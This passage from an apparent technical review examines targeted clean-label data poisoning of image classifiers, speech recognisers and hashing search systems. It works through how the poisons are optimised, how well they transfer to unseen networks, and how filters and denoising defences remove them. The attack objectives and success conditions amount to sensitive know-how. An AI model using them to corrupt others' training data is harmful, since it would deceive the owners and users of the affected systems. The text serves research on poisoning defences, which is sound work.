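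Schwarzschild and colleagues also made poisons on a ResNet-18 and tested them on an unseen architecture, MobileNetV2, keeping all other conditions as favourable to Convex Polytope as before. Success fell from 88% to 16%, even with the large budget and no augmentation. With success already this low, the other changes could lower it only a little further when the benchmark combined them all.

### One network instead of eighteen

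The polytope attacks rely on an ensemble of networks to transfer to unseen ones, but the benchmark's main table leaves out the ensemble. Its black-box column therefore measures how well poisons made on a single network transfer. This is useful for judging an attacker with few resources, but it doesn't test the attack that Zhu and colleagues proposed.

In an appendix, Schwarzschild and colleagues did use several architectures. This raised Convex Polytope's black-box rates and brought them much closer to the white-box rates:

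| Poisons among 2,500 images | One network: white-box / black-box | Ensemble: white-box / black-box |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% / 8% | 22% / 22% |
| 100 | 38% / 2.5% | 33% / 28% |
| 250 | 49% / 5% | 47% / 37% |

With 50 poisons, the ensemble eliminates the gap. This and the gray-box result are the best evidence that the benchmark's black-box rates are low mainly because it didn't use an ensemble.

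It can't be the only reason. Zhu and colleagues got about 50% success by altering a tenth of the poison class, while here the ensemble reached 22% with a fifth of the class and 37% with all 250 images. The smaller budget and the augmentation presumably account for some of the remaining difference. The appendix doesn't name the networks in the ensemble, and if they included a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2, the "black-box" victims were actually gray-box.

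Schwarzschild and colleagues ran Bullseye Polytope without an ensemble and measured 8.5% success. The full attack may do far better under the same rules, but their results don't show how much better.

### Training from scratch

The benchmark also includes victims that train from random weights, a setting neither polytope attack was designed for. The attacker alters 500 of the 50,000 images on CIFAR-10 and 250 of the 100,000 on TinyImageNet.

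Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the attacks with *gradient matching*, a method built for this situation and introduced in *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020). It manipulates the gradients used in training instead of positions in feature space. A network learns by moving its weights against the gradient of its loss on the training images. The attacker wants the victim to train on the target labelled "ship", but can't insert a falsely labelled image. So the attacker alters correctly labelled ship images until training on them pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would.

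Write $g_t$ for the gradient that the target would produce with the poison class as its label, and $g_j$ for the gradient that poison $j$ produces with its own correct label. The attack minimises

$$1 - \frac{g_t \cdot \sum_j g_j}{\|g_t\| \, \big\|\sum_j g_j\big\|} .$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the loss is 0 when the directions are the same and 1 when they are at right angles. If $g_t$ is (3, 4) and the poisons' gradients add up to (0.6, 0.8), the loss is 0, although the second vector is one fifth as long. Geiping and colleagues compare only directions because the length of the gradients varies a lot during training.

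They compute all this on a single clean network whose weights stay fixed. In every step they shift, crop or flip the poisons at random, so that the perturbation still works after the victim's augmentation. They repeat this from several random starts and keep the set of poisons with the lowest loss. By their estimate, MetaPoison, which simulates training steps, takes about as much computation as 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, while gradient matching takes about as much as one.

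| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10, VGG11 | CIFAR-10, average | TinyImageNet, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.3% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% | 2.3% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% | 32% |

On CIFAR-10 the polytope attacks fail. Convex Polytope succeeded in 2 of 300 attempts (0.7%), about as many as ordinary classification errors would produce. Gradient matching works, but its success also depends on the architecture, falling from 45% on ResNet-18, the network the attacker has, to 8% on VGG11.

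The TinyImageNet result surprised Aghakhani and colleagues, who note that their attack beat gradient matching by 12 points there. But with 25 trials of each attack, that is 11 successes against 8, and the gap is smaller than its standard error of about 14 points. The 44% success rate has held up reasonably well in other tests. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports 40% on the first ten sets of poisons from the benchmark, and Han and colleagues got 30% in 20 trials.

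Bullseye Polytope survives training from scratch on TinyImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. The poisons make up half of their class on TinyImageNet and a tenth on CIFAR-10, but a later experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that this doesn't explain the different results. They trained a VGG-16 on TinyImageNet with only 50 poisons, a tenth of the poison class, and Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 34% to 75% of attempts, depending on the group of targets.

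The number of clean images per class is a more plausible explanation. A TinyImageNet class has 500 training images and a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000, so a TinyImageNet target has far fewer clean neighbours to keep its classification from changing. Networks trained on clean data also learn the TinyImageNet classes less well, reaching about 60% test accuracy. Nobody has isolated the effect of class size, for instance by training on CIFAR-10 with most of the images removed.

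### Hard and easy targets

Some targets are also harder to attack than others when the victim trains from scratch. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean networks from different random starts for 40 epochs each. For every test image, they computed the share of epochs, across all the networks, in which the network classified it correctly. They call this share *ergodic prediction accuracy*. Gradient matching succeeded in 22% of attempts on a car picture with a score of 0.9988, and in 99% of attempts on another with a score of 0.03.

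For Bullseye Polytope the contrast is sharper. Xu and colleagues tried it on VGG-13 networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with two different poison classes:

| Targets | Bullseye Polytope, first poison class | Bullseye Polytope, second poison class | Gradient matching, first | Gradient matching, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score (hardest) | 0% | 0% | 9% | 22% |
| Middle | 3% | 0% | 97% | 78% |
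| Lowest score (easiest) | 69% | 66% | 100% | 100% |

The result for the middle group agrees with the benchmark, where Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 1% of random targets against a VGG11. Most test images are not easy targets, so an attack that works only on the easiest ones will have a very low average success rate.

The groups are small. The reported averages and standard deviations are consistent with four targets per group and eight training runs each. If so, the attack failed on one of the four easiest targets in every run, for both poison classes. Some successes on the easiest targets may also not be due to poisoning, because a picture that clean networks usually get wrong may already be classified as the poison class. In a separate analysis of gradient matching, Xu and colleagues removed 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of target and poison class for this reason, but they don't mention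 doing so for the VGG-13 test.

Their transfer-learning test avoids that problem because they kept only targets that all the clean classifiers got right at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope failed on about half of the hard targets in this test. Across all the hard targets, though, it raised the classifier's confidence in the poison class by an average of 48 percentage points, compared with 66 on the easy ones. The attack must therefore have come close to succeeding on many of the targets where it failed.

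The score is useful only on some datasets. On TinyImageNet it did not predict which targets would resist attack. For one poison class, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 72% of attempts on the highest-scoring targets, which should have been the hardest, and 34% on the lowest-scoring ones. Xu and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, since the networks' predictions during training are erratic with so few images per class. On CIFAR-10 the score predicts the success of Bullseye Polytope better than that of gradient matching. Over 200 random targets from one class, its correlation with the success rate was −0.51 for Bullseye Polytope and −0.14 for gradient matching.

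Neither polytope paper reports such a score for its 50 frogs, so some of the difference between their results and the benchmark's could come from the choice of targets. In Aghakhani and colleagues' results, the first five of those frogs seem to have been about twice as easy to attack as the rest.

### After 2021

Later researchers have mostly repeated the easy half of the benchmark, in which the attacker has the victim's exact extractor. Han and colleagues did so, as did *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, which left out Convex Polytope on the ground that Bullseye Polytope is strictly better. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* tests a case missing from the benchmark, in which the victim starts from the extractor the attacker knows and retrains all of it. Bullseye Polytope succeeded there with 16 of 20 sets of poisons.

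Xu and colleagues also chose the white-box setting, because they wanted to measure the strongest possible threat. That is sensible for studying defences, but it adds nothing to the benchmark's evidence on black-box attacks. The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) concluded that the performance of targeted attacks, especially in black-box settings, "still demands further investigation".

Researchers do test newer attacks on unseen architectures. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) uses an image generator to produce the base images and makes the poisons using a ResNet-18. It reports higher success on other architectures than gradient matching, but doesn't compare against the polytope attacks.

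There appears to be no published test of either polytope attack on the kinds of extractor that many people now use. These include vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes words; CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with captions; and other extractors that learn without class labels. The nearest experiments are attacks of a different kind:

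- *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) poisons a classifier on top of a vision transformer that learned from ImageNet without labels. The aim is to lower accuracy in general, and the conclusions from convolutional networks carried over.
- *Megatron* (2024) makes correctly labelled poisons whose features in a vision transformer match those of a chosen picture, much as Feature Collision does. But the chosen picture carries a trigger pattern, so this is a backdoor attack.
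- *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) corrupts the unlabelled pictures from which the extractor itself learns, so that the finished extractor gives the target nearly the same features as pictures of another class.
- *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) defends CLIP against an attacker who adds pictures with misleading captions to the pre-training data.

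The *Megatron* method at least indicates that an attacker can steer a transformer's features with small pixel changes, which both polytope attacks need to do. It is an open question whether five or fifty poisons could surround a target in such a feature space and keep it in their class despite the clean images there.

An attacker can download a public vision transformer or CLIP model as easily as the victim can, so the white-box case would matter most for these models. If the benchmark's results carry over from convolutional networks, its white-box success rates of 85% and 100% would be a closer guide than its 8.5% and 10.5% on unseen networks.

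## Can the attack reach beyond a single image?

So far the attacker has known the exact picture that the victim's network will classify. That is realistic for an image file, but not for a physical object. Schwarzschild and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants a system to stop recognising the attacker's own red car as a car. The attacker can photograph the car before making the poisons, but the system will later classify photos taken from another angle and in different light.

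Schwarzschild and colleagues could not take new photographs of the objects in CIFAR-10, so they flipped each target left to right after making the poisons. They used the setups closest to each attack's original test, where the attacker has the victim's exact network. On the mirror images, Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7% and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. They did not run Bullseye Polytope in this test.

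The 7% and 40% results come from different setups, so the gap between them doesn't prove that surrounding the target is more robust than colliding with it. In the Feature Collision experiment, the victim retrained every layer, and each poison contained a copy of the target at 30% opacity. A flipped target no longer lines up with that copy. In the Convex Polytope experiment, the poisons contained no copy of the target, and the victim's feature extractor stayed frozen.

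Schwarzschild and colleagues treat the flip as a mild change, and so take success on flipped targets as an upper bound on success with new photographs. This bound may not hold for every new photograph, because the networks in these two setups were trained without flipped copies. A mirror image could therefore change the features more than a photograph taken a few degrees to one side.

### Aiming at the average of several photographs

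Aghakhani and colleagues answer the objection with a small change to Bullseye Polytope. The attacker takes $N$ photographs of the object, $x_t^{(1)}, \dots, x_t^{(N)}$, and averages their feature vectors in each substitute network $i$:

$$\bar{t}^{(i)} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \phi^{(i)}(x_t^{(n)}) .$$

This average replaces the single target's feature vector in the Bullseye loss. The attacker still makes only five poisons.

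Even perfect poisons guarantee less when the attack targets several photographs, because the hull guarantee covers only their average. The poison class's lead at that average is the average of its leads at the individual photographs. If its leads at three photographs are 3, 1 and −1, the average lead is 1, but the classifier still labels the third photograph correctly.

A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests why averaging should help with new photographs. Suppose the feature vectors of the object's photographs scatter independently around a common centre, with an expected squared distance of $\sigma^2$ from it. The expected squared distance from a new photograph to the average of $N$ old ones is then

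$$\sigma^2 \left( 1 + \frac{1}{N} \right).$$

The expected squared distance between the average and a new photograph is $2\sigma^2$ with one photograph, $1.2\sigma^2$ with five and $1.1\sigma^2$ with ten. The typical distance is about 23% smaller with five photographs than with one, and 26% smaller with ten, so most of the benefit should come from the first few. Averaging can't remove the $\sigma^2$ that comes from the new photograph's own distance from the centre.

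### The car test

Aghakhani and colleagues tested this version on the Multi-View Car dataset, which has pictures of 20 cars taken every 3 to 4 degrees through a full turn. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 misclassified these cars, they most often labelled them as ships, so the researchers chose frog as the poison class to avoid counting such errors as successful attacks. They also kept only the 14 cars that the networks classified correctly more than 90% of the time, which makes the test harder for the attacker.

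The attacker used 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 photographs, evenly spaced around the car, and success was measured on the remaining angles. In linear transfer learning, Bullseye Polytope's success rate rose from about a third with one photograph to 49.56% with five, a gain of more than 16 percentage points. In end-to-end fine-tuning, five photographs raised the success rate of BP-3x by 12 points. With five photographs, Bullseye Polytope's success rate was 14 points higher than Convex Polytope's, and it ran 59 times faster.

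The gain from extra photographs is probably real, since it appears in both kinds of training, but its size is uncertain. With 14 cars, one car changing from complete failure to complete success adds about 7 points, so a 16-point gain is equivalent to little more than two such changes. An average success rate near 50% could mean that the attack works from every angle on half the cars, or from half the angles on every car. The difference matters to the attacker because only in the first case could a car drive past a camera without being recognised in any frame.

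The unseen views were also easier than new photographs would be. With five photographs taken 72 degrees apart, no view is more than 36 degrees from one the attacker used, and some are only 3 or 4 degrees away. All the pictures come from the same turn of the car, so the test provides little evidence about changes in weather or camera, although the method is meant to handle changes in lighting too. The researchers also shrank the pictures from 376 × 250 pixels to 32 × 32, the size of a CIFAR-10 image. This leaves about one pixel for every 92 in the original and removes much of the detail that changes with the angle.

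Aghakhani and colleagues argue that this is also a more realistic test of transfer learning, because the victim takes a network pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tunes it on the car dataset. With one photograph and end-to-end fine-tuning, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 51% of the time and Convex Polytope 34%. However, Aghakhani and colleagues don't fully describe the fine-tuning data. The poisons are pictures of frogs and the car dataset has none, so at least some of the fine-tuning images must have come from elsewhere, presumably CIFAR-10. They also write that they kept the settings of the single-image tests, where all 500 fine-tuning images come from CIFAR-10. If they used the same fine-tuning data here, only the targets came from a new source, and the victim's task was the same as before.

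### The same objective on speech

Three of the five researchers who developed Bullseye Polytope also helped adapt it to sound. In *VenoMave*, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) attacked a speech recogniser so that it would transcribe one word in one recording incorrectly, for example turning "three eight two" into "three nine two". *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) describes this as the first targeted poisoning attack on such systems and notes that there was little other work on poisoning audio.

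The recogniser is a *hybrid* system. It cuts a recording into short overlapping frames, and a neural network estimates which *state*, or part of a word, each frame belongs to. A separate language model then finds the most probable sequence of words. The attacker therefore has to change the labels of several frames in a row, which the attack does in three steps:

1. It picks a sequence of states that spells the new word. If the middle state of "nine" is three times as common in the training data as the first, the sequence repeats it more often.
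2. For each frame of the target recording, it picks training frames that already carry the desired state as their label. It uses more of them when the frame's true state is common, because the poisons must then compete with more clean frames near the target.
3. It alters those frames to minimise the Bullseye Polytope loss.

The victim trains the recogniser from scratch, a setting in which Bullseye Polytope almost always failed on CIFAR-10. To deal with this, Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues train new substitute networks from scratch in every round, on data that already contains the current poisons, and then adjust the poisons to suit those networks. After each round they train one more network on the poisoned data and stop if it outputs the word they want.

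The attack succeeded on 26 of 30 randomly chosen recordings (86.67%) from TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digits, after altering an average of 25.44 seconds of audio, or 0.17% of the training set. The attacker has to intervene more widely than that percentage suggests, because the altered audio was spread over about 388 samples. If each is a separate recording, the attacker altered audio in about 4.5% of the 8,623 training recordings.

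The number of substitute networks mattered here too. The attack succeeded 43.33% of the time with one network, 76.67% with two and 86.67% with eight, while ten did slightly worse than eight. The stopping rule may inflate these figures, since a run ends as soon as the poisons have misled one newly trained network. But the finished poisons also worked 80% to 86.67% of the time against victim networks with other architectures, other training settings or both, so luck in the last round can't explain most of the successes.

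The attack also worked without the victim's training data. When the researchers gave the attacker recordings from 56 of the speakers and trained the victim on the other 56, the success rate was still 86.67%. In the corresponding image test, where the substitutes and the victims shared no training images, both polytope attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable, because the speech networks were small and much alike, all with two or three hidden layers and between about 55,000 and 100,000 parameters.

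On Speech Commands, a larger collection with 35 words, the paper reports an 80% success rate over 15 attacks, but its list of individual attacks shows only 11 successes (73%).

The researchers also tested whether the attack survives a change in the target by simulating the target recording played aloud in three rooms, each with four amounts of echo. The success rate fell from 86.67% to between 33.33% and 73.33%, and was lowest in the largest room with the longest echo. The attacker had not accounted for room acoustics when making the poisons. Averaging over several simulated rooms, as the car version averages over several angles, might have helped, but the researchers did not try it.

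The researchers also tested whether people still give the poisons their original labels, which neither polytope paper did for images. When 23 English speakers transcribed samples from 12 successful attacks, they gave 87.08% of them the original text, so about one poison in eight was not clean-label in practice. In the altered frames, the speech was on average only about 2 decibels louder than the added noise. When the researchers limited the noise to what people can hardly hear, allowing a margin of 30 decibels, the success rate halved to 43.33% and listeners transcribed the poisons no better.

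### Later attacks match gradients instead

Later research on changing targets and other kinds of system has mostly turned to gradient matching, in which the poisons push the victim's weights in the same direction as a mislabelled target would. *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024) extends the target from one image to a set of varying physical objects. It cites Bullseye Polytope but builds on gradient matching, with a new loss that compares the distance between gradients as well as their directions. It reports better generalisation than earlier methods. Han and colleagues used the single-target version of Bullseye Polytope in their 2026 tests.

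Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Image May be Dangerous*, attacked image search systems that use *deep hashing*. In these systems, a network turns each picture into a short string of bits, and a search returns the stored pictures whose strings differ from the query's in the fewest places. The attacker poisons the training data so that one unaltered query picture brings up pictures from a category the attacker has chosen. The researchers count an attack as successful if more than 30% of the first 40 results belong to that category.

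Li and colleagues mention Convex Polytope only as earlier work that is less effective when the victim trains from scratch. Their attack matches gradients and, like the attack on physical objects, also penalises the distance between the gradients. The attacker first trains a substitute network with the victim's architecture on 10% of the victim's data. The table compares their attack with ordinary gradient matching for two hashing methods, CSQ and DPN.

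| Dataset | Share of images poisoned | Hashing method | Gradient matching | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | CSQ | 32.2% | 38.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25% | DPN | 54.0% | 54.5% |
| ImageNet100 | 0.05% | CSQ | 52.2% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet100 | 0.05% | DPN | 79.5% | 82.6% |

The extra term helps a lot with CSQ on ImageNet100, a set of 100 classes of larger photographs, but hardly at all with DPN on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded about 36% of the time against ResNet34 and 16% to 20% of the time against VGG11, when neither architecture was in the substitute ensemble of four networks.

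The attack also worked after small changes to the query picture. On CIFAR-10 with CSQ, it succeeded 69% of the time with the original picture, 70% with random noise added and 65% after JPEG compression. Both changes are much milder than a new camera angle.

In principle, the hull argument also applies to hashing. If the network computes each bit as the sign of a linear score on the features, a query picture whose features lie inside the poisons' hull would share every bit on which the poisons agree, and a search would return pictures like the poisons. Li and colleagues did not compare against a polytope attack, so their results don't show whether this would work as well as gradient matching.

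## Can the victim find and remove the poisons?

The victims so far have trained on every picture they received, but a more careful victim could search for the poisons first. The poisons are labelled "ship" but should lie close to clean frogs in feature space. People can't see this in the pictures, but the victim can measure it with a feature extractor.

### Two filters

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this clue into a filter. *Deep k-NN* compares each training image with its neighbours in feature space, before the victim trains on anything:

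1. Compute the distance from the image's feature vector to that of every other training image.
2. Take the $k$ nearest images and count their labels.
3. Discard the image if its own label is not the most common one. If its label ties for first place, keep it.

The filter discards a poison that lies among the frogs unless other poisons outnumber the frogs in its $k$ nearest neighbours. Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ of more than twice the number of poisons, but a slightly smaller value is enough because a poison doesn't count as its own neighbour. In the worst case, its nearest neighbours are the other $n_p - 1$ poisons, and the remaining $k - (n_p - 1)$ are frogs. The frogs are the majority if $k > 2n_p - 2$, so $k$ must be at least 9 for five poisons and 19 for ten.

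The victim doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues suggest setting $k$ to between one and two times the number of images in the largest class. In the polytope tests, where each class has 50 fine-tuning images, a $k$ of 50 should handle up to 25 poisons. A much larger $k$ is harmful because a clean image's neighbourhood then includes whole other classes.

For each class, the *centroid filter* averages the feature vectors of all images with that label to find the centre, then discards the fixed fraction $\mu$ of images farthest from it. Poisons labelled "ship" should be among the farthest ships, since the attacker has moved their feature vectors towards a frog's.

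Peri and colleagues tested both filters on 102 sets of five Convex Polytope poisons that had succeeded against an undefended victim. Deep k-NN with $k = 50$ removed all 510 poisons and 4.3% of the clean images. The centroid filter removed 509 poisons and 9.1% of the clean images. Test accuracy was 93.9% with deep k-NN and 93.4% with the centroid filter, compared with about 94% for ordinary training.

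### The filters against both polytope attacks

Aghakhani and colleagues ran the same two filters against both attacks in their linear transfer test, stopping each attack after 800 iterations. The table shows the attacks' success rates after Deep k-NN filtering.

| $k$ | Bullseye Polytope, 5 poisons | Convex Polytope, 5 poisons | Bullseye Polytope, 10 poisons | Convex Polytope, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
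| No filter | 42.5% | 37.25% | 57.75% | 51.25% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 6.75% | 49.25% | 14% |
| 3 | 11.75% | 1.5% | 38.75% | 11% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 0% | 31.25% | 3.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.25% | 26.5% | 2.25% |
| 18 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope resists the filter much better at small values of $k$. With five poisons and $k = 1$, the filter removed an average of 4.28 Convex Polytope poisons but only 3.18 Bullseye Polytope poisons. A poison survives $k = 1$ only if its nearest neighbour is labelled as a ship, so more of the Bullseye poisons must have had another poison or a clean ship as their nearest neighbour. The counts don't show which was more common.

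The advantage disappears once $k$ is large enough for the frogs to win every vote, and the thresholds of 9 and 19 match the table well. The 26.5% success rate with ten poisons at $k = 10$ is therefore due more to a badly chosen $k$ than to a weakness in the filter. The recommended value of 50 would have stopped both attacks.

Deep k-NN also removes fairly few clean images. At $k = 10$ it removed about 26 of the 500 images, five of them poisons and 21 clean. With ten poisons it removed about 31, so the number of clean images lost stayed the same. The extractor probably places these clean images in the wrong class, so the defense would remove them even without an attack. Aghakhani and colleagues object that the precision is low, since four out of five discarded images are clean. Low precision matters more when the victim's task is harder than CIFAR-10 and the extractor has not already learned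 to separate the classes.

The centroid filter is much weaker. It also stopped both attacks with five poisons, but only by removing a tenth of every class, or 50 images in total. With ten poisons, it had to remove 90 images to get Bullseye Polytope down to 3%. It ranked images almost perfectly in these tests. With ten poisons and $\mu = 0.1$, all five of the ships it discarded were poisons. The clean images it removed came from the other nine classes, which contain no poisons.

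With 25 poisons the ranking also seems to fail. Removing 40% of the data lowered Bullseye Polytope's success only from 75% to 70%. This many poisons shift the centre towards themselves. If all the clean ships were at 0 on a line and all the poisons at 10, then 45 clean ships and five poisons would put the centre at 1, nine times as far from the poisons as from the clean ships. With 25 of each, the centre would be at 5, equally far from both groups. The filter also discards frogs, including some that might have kept the target in its true class. Aghakhani and colleagues similarly argue that the remaining poisons carry more weight in a smaller dataset.

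### When the neighbours can't outvote the poisons

A larger $k$ doesn't help Deep k-NN if the victim has too few clean frogs. If the victim has only ten and the attacker has 25 poisons near the target, each poison has up to 24 other poisons labeled ship and at most ten frogs around it, so the majority label is ship. Aghakhani and colleagues found that most poisons passed the filter when they outnumbered the clean images of the true class, and the attack stayed active.

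Peri and colleagues had already noticed that the filter gets worse when the true class is small. To counter this, they copy the images of every small class until all classes are the same size, then run the vote. With five poisons, this restored almost perfect protection at every class size they tried. In the example above, copying would give the ten frog images 50 votes. It should help even when the poisons outnumber the frog images, provided the original frog images are near the target.

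Copying can't help if the target belongs to none of the victim's classes, because no class in the training set then surrounds the poisons. An attacker might, for example, want an unfamiliar object to pass as a ship. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this with ten pictures of flowers as targets. With $k = 50$, which fully stops the attack on a CIFAR-10 target, the attack on a flower still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it required a $k$ above 150, which removed more than 70 images, 45 of them clean.

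A victim can't easily rule this case out. A deployed classifier will process many objects that its designers didn't plan for, and the victim doesn't know which one the attacker is targeting.

### Filtering larger datasets

Later researchers tested defences on training sets of 50,000 images or more, usually with 500 poisons and in the white-box setting. EPIC, the defence from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, looks for poisons during training. Every few epochs it computes each image's last-layer gradient. Within each class it picks central images, called medoids, and assigns every other image to the medoid with the most similar gradient. It then drops any medoid with no other images assigned to it. The idea is that a working poison's gradient differs from those of its own class, and from those of the other poisons because each one started from a different picture.

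In the EPIC paper's own tests, EPIC cut Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 86% to 1% when the victim froze the feature extractor and from 80% to 0% when the victim retrained every layer. Accuracy rose slightly in both cases. When the victim trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, the success rate fell from 40% to 0%, but accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.5%.

Han and colleagues got worse results for EPIC when they compared it with their own defence, SAGE, in 2026. SAGE starts from a small set of images that an expert has inspected. By default there are 22 of them: two clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and two confirmed poisons. A feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100 measures the similarity between each remaining training image $i$ and each inspected image $j$. SAGE then estimates the probability that image $i$ is a poison as

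$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}} g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity, $g_j$ is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches count. It discards the image if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose $\tau$ is 13, and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images. Each poison then gets about 13.5 times the weight of a clean image, and the estimate is 0.57, so SAGE discards the image.

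The table shows how well the defences worked against Bullseye Polytope with a budget of 8 brightness steps. The CIFAR-10 victim trained only the final layer, and the TinyImageNet victim trained from scratch. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes it by 5 percentage points.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: success | CIFAR-10: images removed (poisons among them) | TinyImageNet: success | TinyImageNet: images removed (poisons among them) |
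|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | none | 30% | none |
| SAGE | 0% | 847 (500 of 500) | 10% | 187 (126 of 250) |
| Deep k-NN | 20% | 252 (65 of 500) | 20% | 220 (78 of 250) |
| EPIC | 10% | 9,243 (448 of 500) | 30% | 40,036 (87 of 250) |

EPIC discarded 18% of the CIFAR-10 images without reducing accuracy, because the extractor was frozen and already good. On TinyImageNet it discarded 40% of the data, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7%, and the attack succeeded as often as before. The EPIC paper's drop in attack success from 40% to 0% is based on only four successful attacks, and Han and colleagues' result on six, which is too few to tell how well EPIC works in those settings.

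Deep k-NN caught only 13% of the CIFAR-10 poisons, even though $k$ was the size of a class, as Peri and colleagues recommend. Most of the poisons probably weren't among the frogs, because Bullseye Polytope needs only the average of the poisons to reach the target, and 8 brightness steps may not move a single picture very far. The filter found more poisons when the attacker's budget was larger, 176 at 16 steps and 219 at 22.

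It is odd, then, that removing so few poisons stopped 16 of the 20 attacks. The EPIC paper may explain why. In transfer learning, the smallest group of poisons it found that could make an attack succeed was around 90% of them. If so, losing 13% could be enough to break an attack. But two attacks also survived EPIC, which removed 90% of the poisons on average, so the share of poisons an attack needs must vary a lot between targets.

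SAGE has the best results in the table, but it also starts with the most information. Someone must already have found two poisons and correctly identified 20 clean images. Han and colleagues argue that forensic investigations turn up both kinds of image, but they also cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this type. SAGE is therefore more useful to a victim who has discovered an attack and wants to clean up than to one who only suspects an attack.

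The choice of clean images also matters. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of balancing the classes, SAGE discarded roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images.

### Washing out the perturbations

A victim can also keep every image and try to destroy the perturbations. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) do this in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*. They add random noise to every training image, remove it with an off-the-shelf diffusion model (an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures), and train on the result. The noise swamps the attacker's small pixel changes, and nothing leads the diffusion model to restore them.

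They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, a budget of 16 brightness steps and an attacker who knew the victim's network. Their comparison with other defences against Bullseye Polytope gave these results:

| Defence | Success rate | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.5% |
| Diffusion denoising, noise level 0.1 | 0% | 93.3% |
| Training with differential privacy | 7% | 93.9% |
| Friendly noise | 10% | 90.2% |
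| Deep k-NN, $k = 500$ | 25% | 93.7% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 90.3% |

Denoising also cut Convex Polytope's success rate from 12.2% to 0%. Against victims the attacker had not seen, Bullseye Polytope's rate fell from 8% to 0% and Convex Polytope's from 2.5% to 0%, though both were already low. The comparison is unfair to Deep k-NN, because it needs a $k$ of at least 999 when there are 500 poisons.

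*Differential privacy* limits how much any one training image can influence the network by capping its gradient and adding noise. *Adversarial training* shows the network altered images during training so that it learns to ignore small changes. Its failure here is surprising because it stopped 98.6% of Convex Polytope attacks in Peri and colleagues' test, though accuracy dropped to 85.2%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the poisons are already adversarial examples, so the training adds little to them. Another difference is that Peri and colleagues' attacker made the poisons on ordinary substitute networks, which may have been too different from the adversarially trained extractor for the poisons to transfer.

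Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman introduced *friendly noise* in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022). For each image, the victim computes the largest change that barely affects the network's output, adds it permanently, and then adds fresh random noise at every training step. The defense did worse in their own test than in Hong and colleagues' table. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 79.4%, too large a drop for most victims to accept. Neither paper explains the difference.

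Pooladzandi, Bhat and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, clean the training images with other generative models, using diffusion models, energy-based models, or both. An energy-based model gives realistic pictures a low score, and the defence moves each training image towards a lower score in small, noisy steps. They report state-of-the-art protection against Bullseye Polytope on three datasets, including CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They also found that the method still works when the generative model is trained on poisoned data, which matters because a victim may have no other source of pictures.

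The main drawback of these methods is computing time. *PUREVQ-GAN* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with a network that rebuilds each image from a limited set of learned codes, which can capture little of a fine perturbation. It takes one pass per image and runs 50 times faster than diffusion methods. Attack success is at most 1.64%, and accuracy is 91–95%.

### What the certificate covers

Hong and colleagues' defence also comes with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't reach the attacks in the table. To get it, the victim adds noise of strength $\sigma$ to the training set, denoises it and trains a classifier, then repeats the whole procedure many times with fresh noise. The classifiers vote on each test image. Let $p$ be a cautious lower estimate of the winning label's share of the votes. If $p$ is above one half, then with high probability no attacker could have changed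 the result by altering the training set by less than

$$\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The size of the alteration is the Euclidean length of all the pixel changes.

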